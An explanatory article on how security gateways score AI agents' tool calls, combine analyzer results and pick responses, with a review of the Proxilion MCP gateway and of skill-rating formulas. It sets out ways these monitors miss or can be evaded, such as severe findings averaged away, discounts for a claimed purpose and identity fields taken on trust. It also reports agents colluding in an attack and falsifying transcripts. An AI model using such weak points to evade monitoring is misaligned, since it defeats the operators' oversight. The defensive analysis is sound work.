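# Composite risk scores and graduated responses in the security monitoring of AI tools

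## From a tool call to a response: scores, weights and thresholds

A composite risk score is a single number that a security monitor computes from several checks on the same event. For AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user), the event is usually a tool call, which is a request by the agent to run a command, read a file, query a service or otherwise act outside the model. The monitor runs several analyzers on the call, each of which looks for one kind of evidence and returns a score. It then combines the scores and compares the result with a series of thresholds. The highest threshold the combined score reaches determines the response, which can range from allowing the call to ending the agent's session.

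Operators screen tool calls because the calls have effects outside the model, many of them irreversible, and because agents make calls faster than people can read them. A recent example is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

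### The call and the gateway

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page describes a host, its clients and a number of servers. The host is the application around the model, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor (Narajala and Habler, *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, 2025). The host creates clients, each client connects to exactly one server, and the server offers tools such as a database query or an email function.

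When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server a short structured message with the method name "tools/call", the tool's name and the arguments. The example on the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page is a weather request with "New York" as its only argument. The page recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but this is hard in practice. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for checking agents' actions before they run, Errico (2026) puts the pace at hundreds of calls a minute and argues that reviewers under that load start approving everything.

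A program usually makes the first inspection. A gateway sits between the agent and its tool servers. In Errico's version, the agent connects to the gateway instead of the servers, and the gateway evaluates every call and forwards the permitted ones. If the gateway breaks down, calls fail rather than going through unchecked. Narajala and Habler also recommend that the gateway reject malformed messages, limit the rate of calls, search tool descriptions, parameters and responses for suspicious patterns, and keep a trace of each request.

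A gateway of this kind can inspect only what travels over MCP. Errico lists direct web requests, raw database connections, local files and shell commands among the things that bypass it. The gateway also lacks the user's original instruction. MCP keeps the full conversation with the host and passes on only the context that a server needs, so the operator must either arrange for the host to send the instruction or infer the purpose from the sequence of calls. But a gateway doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where agents had used a technique that made a transcript display a different command from the one that ran. Operators therefore have good reason to inspect requests before they reach the tool, as well as in the log afterwards.

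### Four analyzers and one number

The running example is a tool call from Errico's paper. A user asks an agent to summarize third-quarter sales for the leadership. The agent queries the customer database, then requests to send an email with the subject line "Customer Data" to an address at an outside company. The request comes with the identities of the user and the agent, the time, and a note that the session has already accessed personal and confidential data.

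Suppose a gateway runs four analyzers on this email, each returning a score from 0 (no evidence) to 100. The analyzers, scores and weights are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Analyzer | What it examines | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool risk | how much harm this tool can do in general | 20 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| Data flow | confidential data leaving the organization | 95 | 0.3 | 28.5 |
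| Text patterns | phrases typical of planted instructions | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Call rate | an unusual number of calls | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| **Composite score** | | | **1.0** | **38.5** |

The formula behind the last column is the weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score from analyzer i, and wᵢ is its weight, which the designer chooses according to how much that analyzer should count. Because the weights sum to 1, S is a weighted average and stays on the same 0 to 100 scale as the individual scores.

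The formula only makes sense if a score of 50 from one analyzer is comparable with a 50 from another. Detectors often use different scales, since one may return a distance and another a count. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), a system that looks for planted documents in the collections from which language models retrieve text, has an optional step that converts each detector's output to a range of 0 to 1 before adding them. Its default weights range from 0.2 to 1.0 and sum to 2.5, so the result is a weighted sum. Dividing it by 2.5 would give a weighted average without changing the order of the items.

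A composite score does nothing until a rule attaches responses to it. With thresholds at 50, 70 and 90, the rule has four tiers:

- S below 50: allow the call.
- S from 50 to below 70: allow it, but alert a person.
- S from 70 to below 90: block it.
- S of 90 or more: terminate the session.

The email scores 38.5. The gateway allows it, the customer data leaves the company, and nobody receives an alert.

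Published systems define the tiers differently. *CARE* (2026), a checker for shell commands, has two thresholds and three outcomes (allow, warn, deny), while Errico's specification adds options such as modifying a call or deferring it until more information arrives. Terminating a session, one of the upper tiers, takes extra work because MCP requests are self-contained and the protocol has no sessions. A gateway must either keep its own session identifiers and refuse every request under the terminated one, or get the host to stop the agent. Blocking a call may not stop an agent from trying again, because the MCP specification advises clients to pass tool errors back to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. This is sensible when the error is a date in the wrong format, but if the gateway reports a refusal in the same form, a hijacked agent is also prompted to retry, which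 is one argument for having a tier above "block".

### What an average hides

The email got through because a weighted average can never exceed its highest input. If m is the largest of the scores, each sᵢ is at most m, so Σ wᵢ sᵢ is at most m × Σ wᵢ, which equals m because the weights sum to 1. Combining evidence this way can therefore only lower the most alarming score or leave it unchanged.

The weights limit the score further, because an analyzer with weight 0.3 can contribute at most 30 points, however strong its evidence. In the example, no analyzer can reach the alert threshold alone, since even the tool-risk analyzer can contribute only 40. The other three analyzers would have had to contribute 21.5 points between them for the email to trigger an alert, but they contributed 10. A call can reach the terminate threshold of 90 only if tool risk scores at least 75, data flow at least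 67 and text patterns at least 50. A high threshold on an average in effect requires most of the analyzers to agree, but many real attacks leave only one kind of trace.

Averaging one severe finding with several mild ones can hide it, a problem security engineers can call masking. It gets worse as a monitor adds analyzers. With equal weights and zeros from all the other analyzers, a score of 95 averages to about 24 in a set of four and 9.5 in a set of ten. A zero from the call-rate analyzer means only that the agent isn't making too many calls. It is not evidence that the email is safe, but the average counts it as if it were.

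*SciTrace* (2026) shows the same effect in a published formula. It describes a safety system for agents that do scientific work. The system's score adds 0.4 if the request is harmful, 0.4 if the combination of steps is risky, and 0, 0.1 or 0.2 depending on whether the tool call itself rates as safe, uncertain or unsafe. The system blocks a call that scores above 0.5, modifies it from 0.4 to 0.5 and allows it below 0.4. A tool call rated unsafe with no other finding scores 0.2, so the system allows it. The paper deliberately gives the tool rating a small weight, and its table of examples includes this case. The rating can change the decision only when there is another finding. For example, a harmful request scores 0.4, which leads to a modified call, but an unsafe tool rating raises the score to 0.6, which leads to a block.

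### The maximum and the product rule

The simplest fix is to use only the highest score. Under this maximum rule, the email scores 95 and the gateway ends the session.

Another formula keeps all the scores but lets them reinforce each other. First rescale them to run from 0 to 1, then compute

S = 1 − Π(1 − sᵢ)

where Π means that the terms are multiplied together. Read each sᵢ as the probability that the problem which analyzer i looks for is really there. Then 1 − sᵢ is the probability that it is absent, the product is the probability that all the problems are absent, and S is the probability that at least one is present. For the email this gives 1 − (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 1.0) = 1 − 0.036, or about 0.96. A zero now does no damage, because it contributes a factor of 1.

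Averaging gives a poor result for that email, but the alternatives might do worse on other calls. One example is a routine email to a new supplier, for which each of the four analyzers returns a mild 20.

| Scores | Weighted sum | Maximum | Product rule (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 95, 10, 0 | 38.5: allow | 95: terminate | 96: terminate |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20: allow | 20: allow | 59: alert |

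The product rule turns four weak signals, each scored 20, into an alert (1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59). If four analyzers have each found a different small oddity, the call deserves more suspicion than any one oddity would justify, and neither the average nor the maximum reflects that. But the formula multiplies the probabilities as though the analyzers were independent. If all four were reacting to the unfamiliar address, there is only one piece of evidence, worth 20, and the rule has counted it four times. The overcount grows with the number of analyzers. Twenty correlated scores of 10 would produce 88, which is high enough to block a call even though each analyzer found little wrong with it.

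Correlation also distorts the weighted sum, though less visibly. Two analyzers with weights of 0.3 and 0.2 that respond to the same feature behave like one analyzer with a weight of 0.5, and the designer who chose the weights may not know it. Duplicate analyzers don't change the maximum, but a high score from any one analyzer, even the least reliable, can stop a call. If four independent analyzers each exceed the threshold on 1% of harmless calls, the maximum exceeds it on 3.9% of them. With twenty such analyzers, it does so on 18%.

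The product rule also needs real probabilities. A score of 0.95 would have to mean that 95 in 100 such calls contain the problem, which is true only if someone has calibrated the analyzer against labeled calls. Most composite scores are not presented as probabilities. *CARE* describes its own additive score as "an auditable risk heuristic, not a learned probability", and that description fits composite scores in general. They rank calls and let an engineer trace why a call ranked high, but a score of 38.5 does not mean a 38.5% chance that the call contains a problem.

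Designers who like the transparency of the average can also keep it and take the worst cases out of its hands. Errico's specification has a class of forbidden actions, such as deleting a production database, which a fixed rule denies before the system weighs any context. A hard rule like this, which fixes the response or sets a minimum score whatever the other analyzers return, would have stopped the email if it covered confidential data going to outside addresses. Its limits are those of the list: it catches what somebody thought to write down. (Monitors can also combine yes-or-no verdicts by AND, OR or voting, or run cheap checks first and costly ones only on what remains.)

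### Counting the errors

An operator choosing among these rules needs to know how a monitor performs over thousands of calls, not just on single ones. Measuring that requires three quantities. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the monitor flags; the remaining attacks are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless calls that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are attacks, which is what a person looking at an alert wants to know. All three depend on the threshold, and lowering it raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

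Precision depends on a fourth number that has nothing to do with the monitor: the base rate, meaning the share of all calls that are attacks. With d for the detection rate, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate,

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

If a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% checks 100,000 calls, of which 10 are attacks, it flags 9 of the attacks and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless calls. Just under 1% of its alerts are therefore attacks, even though it classifies about 99% of the calls correctly.

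Improving detection barely helps. A perfect detection rate would add one true alert to the pile. Cutting the false positives is what changes the picture:

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

Axelsson (1999) brought this argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users that logged a million records a day and suffered two intrusions, each touching about ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 were part of an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a detection rate of 70% and the same false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would be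 real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. The journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds evidence from power stations, mills and ships, where studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Axelsson admitted that his inputs were assumptions, and his conclusion depends on attacks being rare. His calculation stands for ordinary days, but during an episode like the one in July, when hundreds of agents attack at once, a large share of the calls reaching a monitor could be hostile, and the monitor's precision would look very high. Axelsson considered a similar case and remarked that a site where 30% or more of the activity was intrusive would have a serious problem of another sort.

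Recent tests of detectors for AI systems confirm this with measured error rates. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) evaluates detectors of prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in text that a model reads. At a fixed threshold, the better of its fine-tuned detectors has a precision of 0.893 when one input in ten is an injection, 0.431 when it is one in a hundred and 0.070 when it is one in a thousand. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports one detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen harmless run about 88% of the time. At a base rate of 2% it still produces 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% the study calculates a precision of 0.0040, or one real attack in 250 alerts. Several of the study's detectors also flag "hard negatives", harmless runs that resemble attacks, more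 often than ordinary harmless runs. The value of f therefore depends on the mix of harmless work used to measure it, and a precision figure is hard to interpret without a description of that mix.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go astray partway through a task, reports the most encouraging result. A language model acting as judge catches 95.4% of the rogue runs and flags 5.6% of the harmless ones, and about 60% of its alerts are correct. A guard built on fixed patterns catches 86% of the rogue runs but flags 78% of the harmless ones, and only about 9% of its alerts are correct. The comparison between the two is convincing, but the 60% is less so because it assumes that 8.1% of runs are rogue, the share in the test set, which the paper treats as realistic. At the worked example's base rate of 1 in 10,000, only 0.17% of the same judge's alerts would be correct.

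Setting the threshold as a percentile of scores also produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* labels the top 1% of scores as high risk. This keeps the number of alerts predictable, but on 100,000 calls with 10 attacks it would flag about 1,000 calls, and at most 10 of those (1%) could be attacks, however good the underlying score.

A false positive can do more harm in a gateway than in Axelsson's detector, whose alarms went to a security officer who could ignore them. When a gateway responds automatically, a false positive in the block tier stops somebody's work, and one in the terminate tier discards the session. The risk grows with session length. If 1% of harmless calls reach a tier, and each call is an independent draw, a harmless session of 200 calls has an 87% chance of reaching that tier at least once. At 0.1% per call the chance is still 18%.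 At Errico's figure of hundreds of calls a minute, 200 calls is a short session. The even spacing of thresholds at 50, 70 and 90 doesn't show how many harmless calls fall in each tier. An operator can learn that only by running ordinary traffic through the monitor and counting, and can then set each threshold according to the harm an error there would do.

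## Proxilion MCP: 24 analyzers and thresholds at 50, 70 and 90

The thresholds of 50, 70 and 90 are also the defaults of a real gateway, Proxilion MCP. Proxilion (2025) is free software that a company runs on its own servers, between its staff's AI coding assistants and the MCP servers that carry out their tool calls. A GitHub user named clay-good created the repository on 19 November 2025 and last changed it on 4 February 2026, when five users had starred it. The project is tiny and has few visible users, but it is a clear example because it has all four response tiers and its developer published the thresholds along with several scored attacks.

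The developer designed Proxilion MCP with insider threats in mind. Proxilion's *Preventing Insider Threats in AI Coding Assistants* gives three cases: a disgruntled employee who copies the customer database, an attacker who scans the internal network from someone else's account, and an agent that goes beyond its task and opens production passwords. In each case the calls come from inside the company, through an assistant the company installed.

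Proxilion runs 24 analyzers on every call. Twenty-two match the call against known patterns, such as the names of hacking tools, attempts to read password files, uploads to outside addresses and commands that delete data. The other two track the session, one for bursts of requests and the other for the usual sequence of a break-in, in which the intruder explores the network, collects credentials and then sends data out. Six more analyzers, including one that looks for coordinated attacks by several users, run only if the operator configures them.

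Some of these analyzers overlap. Two pattern analyzers list command chaining (several commands joined into one) among their targets, and one pattern analyzer and one session analyzer both respond to automated speed. A single chained command from a fast agent could therefore raise several scores without providing separate evidence for each. Speed is weak evidence in any case, because every assistant behind the gateway is automated.

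The two session analyzers also need the client to send the same session identifier with every call. The gateway keeps the history in a database. If the identifiers are missing or keep changing, neither analyzer works.

### Four modes

The operator chooses one of four modes, which determine what the gateway does with a score. The mode doesn't change the score itself.

| Score | Monitor mode | Alert mode | Block mode | Terminate mode |
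|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | allow and log | allow | allow | allow |
| 50–69 | allow and log | allow and alert | allow and alert | allow and alert |
| 70–89 | allow and log | allow and alert | refuse | refuse |
| 90 and above | allow and log | allow and alert | refuse | refuse and end the session |

A call that scores 88 is only logged in monitor mode. In alert mode it goes through and someone receives a message, and in block and terminate modes the gateway refuses it. Those last two modes differ only at scores of 90 and above. Alert mode treats a score of 95 the same as a score of 50, so whoever reads the alerts has to sort them by score.

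The operator can also change the three thresholds. Raising the block threshold to 80, for example, would let calls scoring 70 to 79 through with an alert, without changing any score or mode.

### The published scores and the missing formula

Proxilion states on the project's web page that each analyzer in an earlier, 25-analyzer version returns a score from 0 to 100 and that the "Composite score is weighted average". It gives no weights, and the examples on the same page contradict this description. The repository's README (its introductory document) does not explain how the gateway combines the 24 scores into one.

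The first example is a scan of an internal network through a hijacked account. In the second, an employee who has given notice exports the production database to a personal storage account. In the third, an engineer handling an incident checks whether a remote-login service is running on a backup server. In the fourth, one attacker makes three calls in a day: a network scan, an attempt to read a credentials file, and an upload to a public text-sharing site. The last three columns of the table below apply other simple rules to the published findings.

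| Example | Findings | Published composite | Plain sum | Highest score | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network scan | 85, +5, +5 | 88 | 95 | 85 | 86 |
| Database export | 75, +10, +15 | 96 | 100 | 75 | 81 |
| Administrator's check | 45, +5, −10 | 40 | 40 | 45 | not defined |
| Day of three calls | 85, 70, 65 | 96 | 220 | 85 | 98 |

Three of the four composites exceed their highest input, which an average can't do. None of the other rules fits all four examples either. The plain sum matches only the administrator's check. The product rule comes close on the network scan and the day of three calls but is 15 points too low on the export. Adding a fixed fraction of the smaller findings to the largest one doesn't work, because the fraction would have to be 84% for the export and 30% for the network scan.

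A weighted average could still explain the scores for the single calls if the "+5" and "+10" are added inside one analyzer, so that the scan scores 95 and the export 100 before averaging. Somewhat lower scores from other analyzers could then bring the averages down to 88 and 96. But this works only if the gateway leaves out every analyzer that found nothing. With equal weights, a score of 100 from one analyzer and zeros from the other 23 would average about 4.

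Leaving the zeros out of the average would fix the worst of the masking, but more evidence against a call could then lead to a milder response. A call with a single finding of 95 would score 95 and end the session. If a second analyzer returned a mild 20, the equal-weight average would fall to 57.5, and the call would go through with an alert.

The developer may also have written the numbers by hand as illustrations. Operators can confirm which rule a given version runs only by reading the source code, and they should do so before changing any threshold. The gateway's replies may not help much, since the sample reply in the README contains a decision, a total of 88 and two matched patterns, but no scores for the individual analyzers.

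The database export example is alarming because the employee has resigned, but the command contains no sign of that. The listed findings are a database dump, compression and an upload to an outside address, all of which would also appear in a routine off-site backup. At a score of 96, terminate mode ends the session, and in the developer's description the employee also loses their account. A legitimate backup with the same features would get the same treatment unless the operator had made an exception for it.

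### The day of three calls

The fourth example shows why the gateway has session analyzers. A scan at 10:00 a.m. scores 85, an attempt on the credentials file at 2:30 p.m. scores 70, and an upload at 6:45 p.m. scores 65. The gateway identifies these as three phases of a break-in and gives a composite score of 96.

The three scores average about 73, so the session analyzer must account for the rest of the 96. If it returned the maximum of 100 and the gateway averaged that with the upload's own 65, the session analyzer would need about 89% of the total weight to produce 96. With that much weight, it would in practice act as a hard rule that ends any session that completes all three phases, whatever the latest call looks like. That rule is reasonable, but an operator who believed the gateway was averaging its evidence wouldn't expect it.

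In the example, the session score adds less in the modes that block. In block mode the gateway would already have refused the scan, which scored 85, and access to the credentials file, which scored exactly 70. The session score changes only the response to the third call, which is refused instead of going through with an alert. Terminate mode also ends the session. By then the attacker has neither a map of the network nor the credentials, so the upload probably contains little of value. The session analyzer evidently counts attempted calls, since two of its three phases are calls that never ran.

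A session score would matter more if no single call reached 70. If the three calls had scored 65, 60 and 55, each would have gone through with an alert. Only the sequence could have triggered a block, and the first two calls would already have run by then. In monitor and alert modes, all three calls run whatever their scores, and the score of 96 produces a log entry or a message.

### Discounts, exceptions and a second opinion

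One of the 22 pattern analyzers, called Legitimacy, exists to lower scores. In the administrator's example, the connection to an internal server scores 45 and the service command adds 5, which makes 50 and would trigger an alert. The conversation mentions an incident response, so Legitimacy subtracts 10 and the call passes silently at 40. (A score of −10 is another departure from the stated range of 0 to 100.)

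A discount of 10 can change the response only when the score is within 10 points of a threshold. With the discount, the network scan would score 78, which is still over the block threshold. This limit matters because a stated purpose is easy to invent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) found that the attackers in the campaign from which Proxilion took its benchmark had posed as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive testing. People who have read that report could mention incident response to lower their scores. The analyzer also needs access to the conversation, which MCP normally leaves with the host application.

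Another scoring tool, grith, bases its discounts on different evidence. Its *Composite scoring* describes a plain sum in which three filters can each subtract 1 point when they recognize something known to be good. An ordinary request to the code-hosting site github.com scores 0.5 for the operation and loses 2 points for a familiar destination. The total of −1.5 is far below the 3.0 at which grith starts holding calls back. An attacker can claim a purpose in a sentence but needs some control over an approved destination to send stolen data there.

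Operators can also write their own rules for Proxilion in a text file. The sample rules in the README allow routine git commands, block a common method of remote control with a score of 95, and let members of the security team run a network scanner that Proxilion would block for anyone else. Allowlists exempt named users from particular patterns, and blocklists give chosen commands a fixed score. All of these are hard rules, and some fix the response at "allow".

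The exemptions depend on correctly identifying the user, but Proxilion does not authenticate anyone. It takes the user's identity from a field in the request, so the developer tells operators to put a login system in front of the gateway. Even then, an attacker who took over a security analyst's account would get that analyst's exemptions, and compromised accounts are one of the three threats the project set out to stop. An exemption for one command on one set of machines would therefore be much safer than one for a person.

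The last way to correct a score is to ask a language model. If the operator turns this option on, the gateway sends calls with scores of 40 to 80 to Anthropic's Claude for a judgment of intent. That range covers both the alert and the block thresholds, where a second opinion is most likely to change the response. The model takes 200 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 5 to 15 for pattern matching.

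A review limited to the middle of the scale can't correct wrong scores at either end. The off-site backup that scored 96 would get no review, and neither would an attack that scored 30. In the worked example, the email with customer data scored 38.5 on invented weights and would have missed review by 1.5 points.

The developer puts the cost at about $0.0015 per analyzed request, or $150 a month for 100,000 requests. That total would require a review of every request, not just the ambiguous ones. The project's own calculator gives $64.06 for the same load. It assumes that 30% of requests are ambiguous and that stored results cover 40% of those, which leaves 18,000 reviews. At $0.0015 each, these would cost $27, so the calculator must use a higher price or include other costs. All three sums are small for a company with 100 developers. The assumption that 30% of requests are ambiguous matters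 more, because it affects the number of false alarms.

### What 5% means at 100,000 calls

The project aims for a false-positive rate below 5%. On 100,000 calls a month, nearly all of them harmless, a rate of 5% would produce about 5,000 false positives. In a company of 100 developers, that averages 50 per developer each month, or two to three every working day. If ten of the 100,000 calls were attacks and the gateway caught all ten, they would make up 0.2% of the flagged calls.

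The target is a single percentage for all three tiers, which is too loose to be useful because ending a session for no reason does far more harm than a needless alert. An operator could reasonably accept alerts on 1% of harmless calls and still want fewer than one in 10,000 to end a session.

The calculator's assumption is also hard to reconcile with the target. If 30% of calls score from 40 to 80, that is 30,000 a month. To keep false positives under 5,000, at least 25,000 of those calls would have to score below 50, in the bottom quarter of the range, or the model review would have to lower their scores below 50. If the scores were spread evenly, about 22,500 calls would score 50 or above. The 30% is an adjustable setting in a cost estimate and may not reflect real traffic, but the developer has published no measured false-positive rate to use instead.

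A load of 100,000 calls a month is also modest, at 1,000 calls for each of the 100 developers. A single agent making 200 calls a minute, the low end of the pace Errico describes, would make 100,000 calls in a little over eight hours.

### A trial in monitor mode

Proxilion recommends running the gateway in monitor mode for at least a week before letting it block anything. The supplied installation starts in this mode, in which the gateway scores and logs each call but lets it through. At the end of the week, the operator can count how many calls reached 50, 70 and 90 to see how each threshold would have affected ordinary work. On its product page, the project advises switching to block mode as the operator tunes the thresholds. Alert mode is a sensible step in between, because it tests whether the security team can keep up with the alerts while all the calls still run.

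To measure the false-positive rate, someone has to review the flagged calls and decide which were harmless. At 100,000 calls a month, or about 23,000 a week, a 5% flag rate would produce roughly 1,170 calls to review each week. A random sample of a few hundred would be enough for the alert tier.

A week is too short for the terminate tier, where errors should be rare and each one is serious. If no harmless call reaches 90 all week, the true rate could still be up to about 3/n at 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb for zero events in n independent trials. For 23,000 calls, that is 0.013%, or about 13 wrongly ended sessions a month. The real uncertainty is larger because calls in the same session resemble one another and so aren't independent. One week may also miss the month-end export, the quarterly penetration test and the next serious outage. The developer names security testing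 and system administration as the legitimate work most likely to set off alerts, and much of that work doesn't happen every week.

The trial also doesn't measure the detection rate. A normal week may contain no attacks, and monitor mode lets through any that occur. An operator who keeps raising the thresholds until the alerts look manageable is therefore tracking false alarms but not missed attacks. A fairer trial would include staged attacks in a test environment, scored with the same settings. The operator also can't learn from a monitor-mode log how often agents would retry after a refusal.

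### The GTG-1002 claim

Proxilion's advertised detection rate against "GTG-1002-class" attacks is 75–85%. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack roughly 30 organizations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In a shorter account, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. It published its findings on 13 November, six days before the Proxilion repository appeared.

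Proxilion says the figure comes from internal testing against one specific attack scenario and that nobody has independently validated it. It also says novel attacks will have lower detection rates until someone adds patterns for them. The project's 358 passing software tests check that the code behaves as its developer intended, but they don't measure how many real attacks it would catch.

The comparison with GTG-1002 can only refer to an insider who uses similar methods through the company's own assistant. The GTG-1002 attackers ran Claude Code on their own infrastructure, as the developer acknowledges, so a gateway at a victim's company would not have seen the agent's tool calls. Some of their methods would suit a pattern matcher, since the group relied on standard open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers. But a pattern matcher would be poorly suited to their practice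 of splitting work into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and the README lists orchestration outside MCP among the things the gateway can't detect.

It is also unclear whether the 75–85% is the share of hostile calls detected or the share of whole attacks. If it is the share of calls, and misses are independent, an 80% detection rate would let three hostile calls all escape less than 1% of the time. If it is the share of attacks, about one in five succeeds without a single flag. The claim also comes without a false-positive rate from the same test, which matters because any monitor can raise its detection rate by lowering its thresholds.

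The project's rates for separate kinds of attack don't resolve this. Proxilion's *Prevent Insider Threats When Your Employees Have AI Coding Assistants* gives 85–90% for data exfiltration, while the page that describes the weighted average gives 70–90%. That page also gives 30–70% for novel techniques and attacks designed to evade patterns. None of these ranges comes with a number of trials, so they are best read as the developer's estimates. The 30–70% range is probably the most relevant to a capable attacker.

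The gateway has known gaps because it inspects only MCP tool calls and recognizes only patterns that somebody has written down. Disguised commands may pass, and an attack spread over months may never form a sequence that the session analyzers can recognize. An authorized employee who takes data using the normal tools in the normal way is hard to distinguish from one doing legitimate work. The developer also warns that no outside party has audited the code.

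In May 2026 the same developer started a new project under the same name. Proxilion (2026) ties each of an agent's actions to the permissions of the person it is acting for, and its README describes policy rules and human approval but no composite score. Emails to outside addresses, mass deletions and external file sharing wait until a person approves them. This rule would have held the customer-data email whatever its score, but it would also hold the harmless email to a new supplier unless the operator had made an exception.

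## Ratings of tools and skills: when one severe finding is averaged away

Proxilion scores a tool call when an agent makes it. Operators can also rate a tool or skill before any agent uses it. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a new task. Users of OpenClaw, an open platform for running agents, share tens of thousands of skills on its marketplace, ClawHub.

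Such a rating describes what a tool could do, because the rater hasn't seen any particular call. An email tool gets the same rating whether it later sends a newsletter or the customer database. The rater has more time than a gateway, enough for a language model to read the whole package. But a rater's errors last longer, because a gateway judges each call separately, while a dangerous skill with a good rating keeps it until somebody rates the skill again. The tool may also change in the meantime. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that MCP doesn't require signatures or fixed versions for tool descriptions, so a server can behave differently after its audit.

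A rating has no effect unless something acts on it. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, ran a skill described as a daily updater. Two scanners had already marked it suspicious, but the agent used it anyway and tried to install an unrelated trading program. The attempt failed only because the test machine denied it administrator rights.

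In the customer-data email, the tool-risk score of 20 was a rating of this kind, and the gateway averaged it with three live findings. If the rating is itself an average, averaging can hide a severe finding first in the rating and again in the gateway's score.

### The Skill Agentic Risk Score

The same paper, published in June 2026, introduces the Skill Agentic Risk Score. A language model reads the skill's instructions, scripts and settings and gives the skill five ratings, each from 0 to 3.

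| Rating | Weight | What a 0 means | What a 3 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: instruction hijacking | 2 | no free text affects the tools | user text enters the instructions unfiltered |
| D: data sensitivity | 1.5 | public data only | health records, private keys, payment details |
| R: irreversibility | 1.5 | reads only | deletions, payments, sent messages |
| B: blast radius | 2 | affects only the user | affects outside systems or third parties |
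| C: chaining | 2 | no added danger with other skills | makes other skills far more dangerous |

Score = (2I + 1.5D + 1.5R + 2B + 2C) / 2.7

The weights add up to 9 and the highest rating is 3, so the largest possible sum is 27. Dividing the sum by 2.7 gives a rescaled weighted average from 0 to 10. A skill is benign below 4.0, suspicious from 4.0 and malicious from 7.0. Suspicious skills go to a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what they do. The final verdict is "malicious" only if the recording shows actual harm.

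| Skill | Weighted sum | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking 3, all others 0 | 6 | 2.2 | benign |
| Hijacking 3, data 3 | 10.5 | 3.9 | benign |
| Hijacking 3, chaining 3 | 12 | 4.4 | suspicious |
| Hijacking 3, blast radius 3, chaining 3 | 18 | 6.7 | suspicious |
| Inbox cleaner: 3, 2, 3, 1, 2 | 19.5 | 7.2 | malicious |

No single rating can add more than 2.2 points, so one top rating alone can't move a skill above "benign". Even three top ratings add up to less than 7.0.

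The verdict in the first row is defensible, because a lone 3 for hijacking describes a skill that outsiders can redirect but that reads only public data, changes nothing and affects only its user. The second verdict is much harder to defend, because that skill handles private keys and takes unfiltered instructions. A judge that detected this combination would probably raise the chaining rating too, and a 1 there would lift the score to 4.6, but the verdict would then depend on the judge recording the same danger twice. Part of the problem is that the score adds the hijacking rating, which mostly reflects how likely harm is, to the data rating, which reflects how severe it would be. Risk assessments often multiply likelihood by severity instead.

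The inbox cleaner, a hypothetical skill in *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), has the opposite problem. It deletes whatever emails its user asks it to find. Nothing about it is hostile, but the score measures potential damage, and the skill could do a lot. *SkillVetBench*, a companion paper, labels the same range "high" instead of "malicious".

### What the tests on 100 skills show

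In the benchmark paper, Hossain and colleagues test their system on 78 skills confirmed as malicious and 22 harmless ones. They report that it rated every malicious skill suspicious or worse and every harmless one benign, while the best of the eight other methods missed 15% of the malicious skills. But the system gave only six of the 78 its "malicious" verdict, so an operator who blocked only that tier would have let the other 72 through.

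The paper also gives the average ratings for each type of attack. With these averages, the formula produces scores between 5.1 and 6.6 for the seven malicious categories and 1.7 for the harmless skills. The typical malicious skill in this test had middling ratings on every measure, and a weighted sum handles that pattern well. The averages don't show how the formula would score a skill with one severe rating and low ratings otherwise.

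The perfect result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's comparison of judges. Four language models rated the same skills, and the share they found vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%. If the 95% refers to all 100 skills, that judge flagged at least 17 harmless ones, and if it refers only to the malicious skills, the judge missed about four. Mean scores also varied widely, from 1.7 to 5.6, so the choice of judge matters more than the exact weights.

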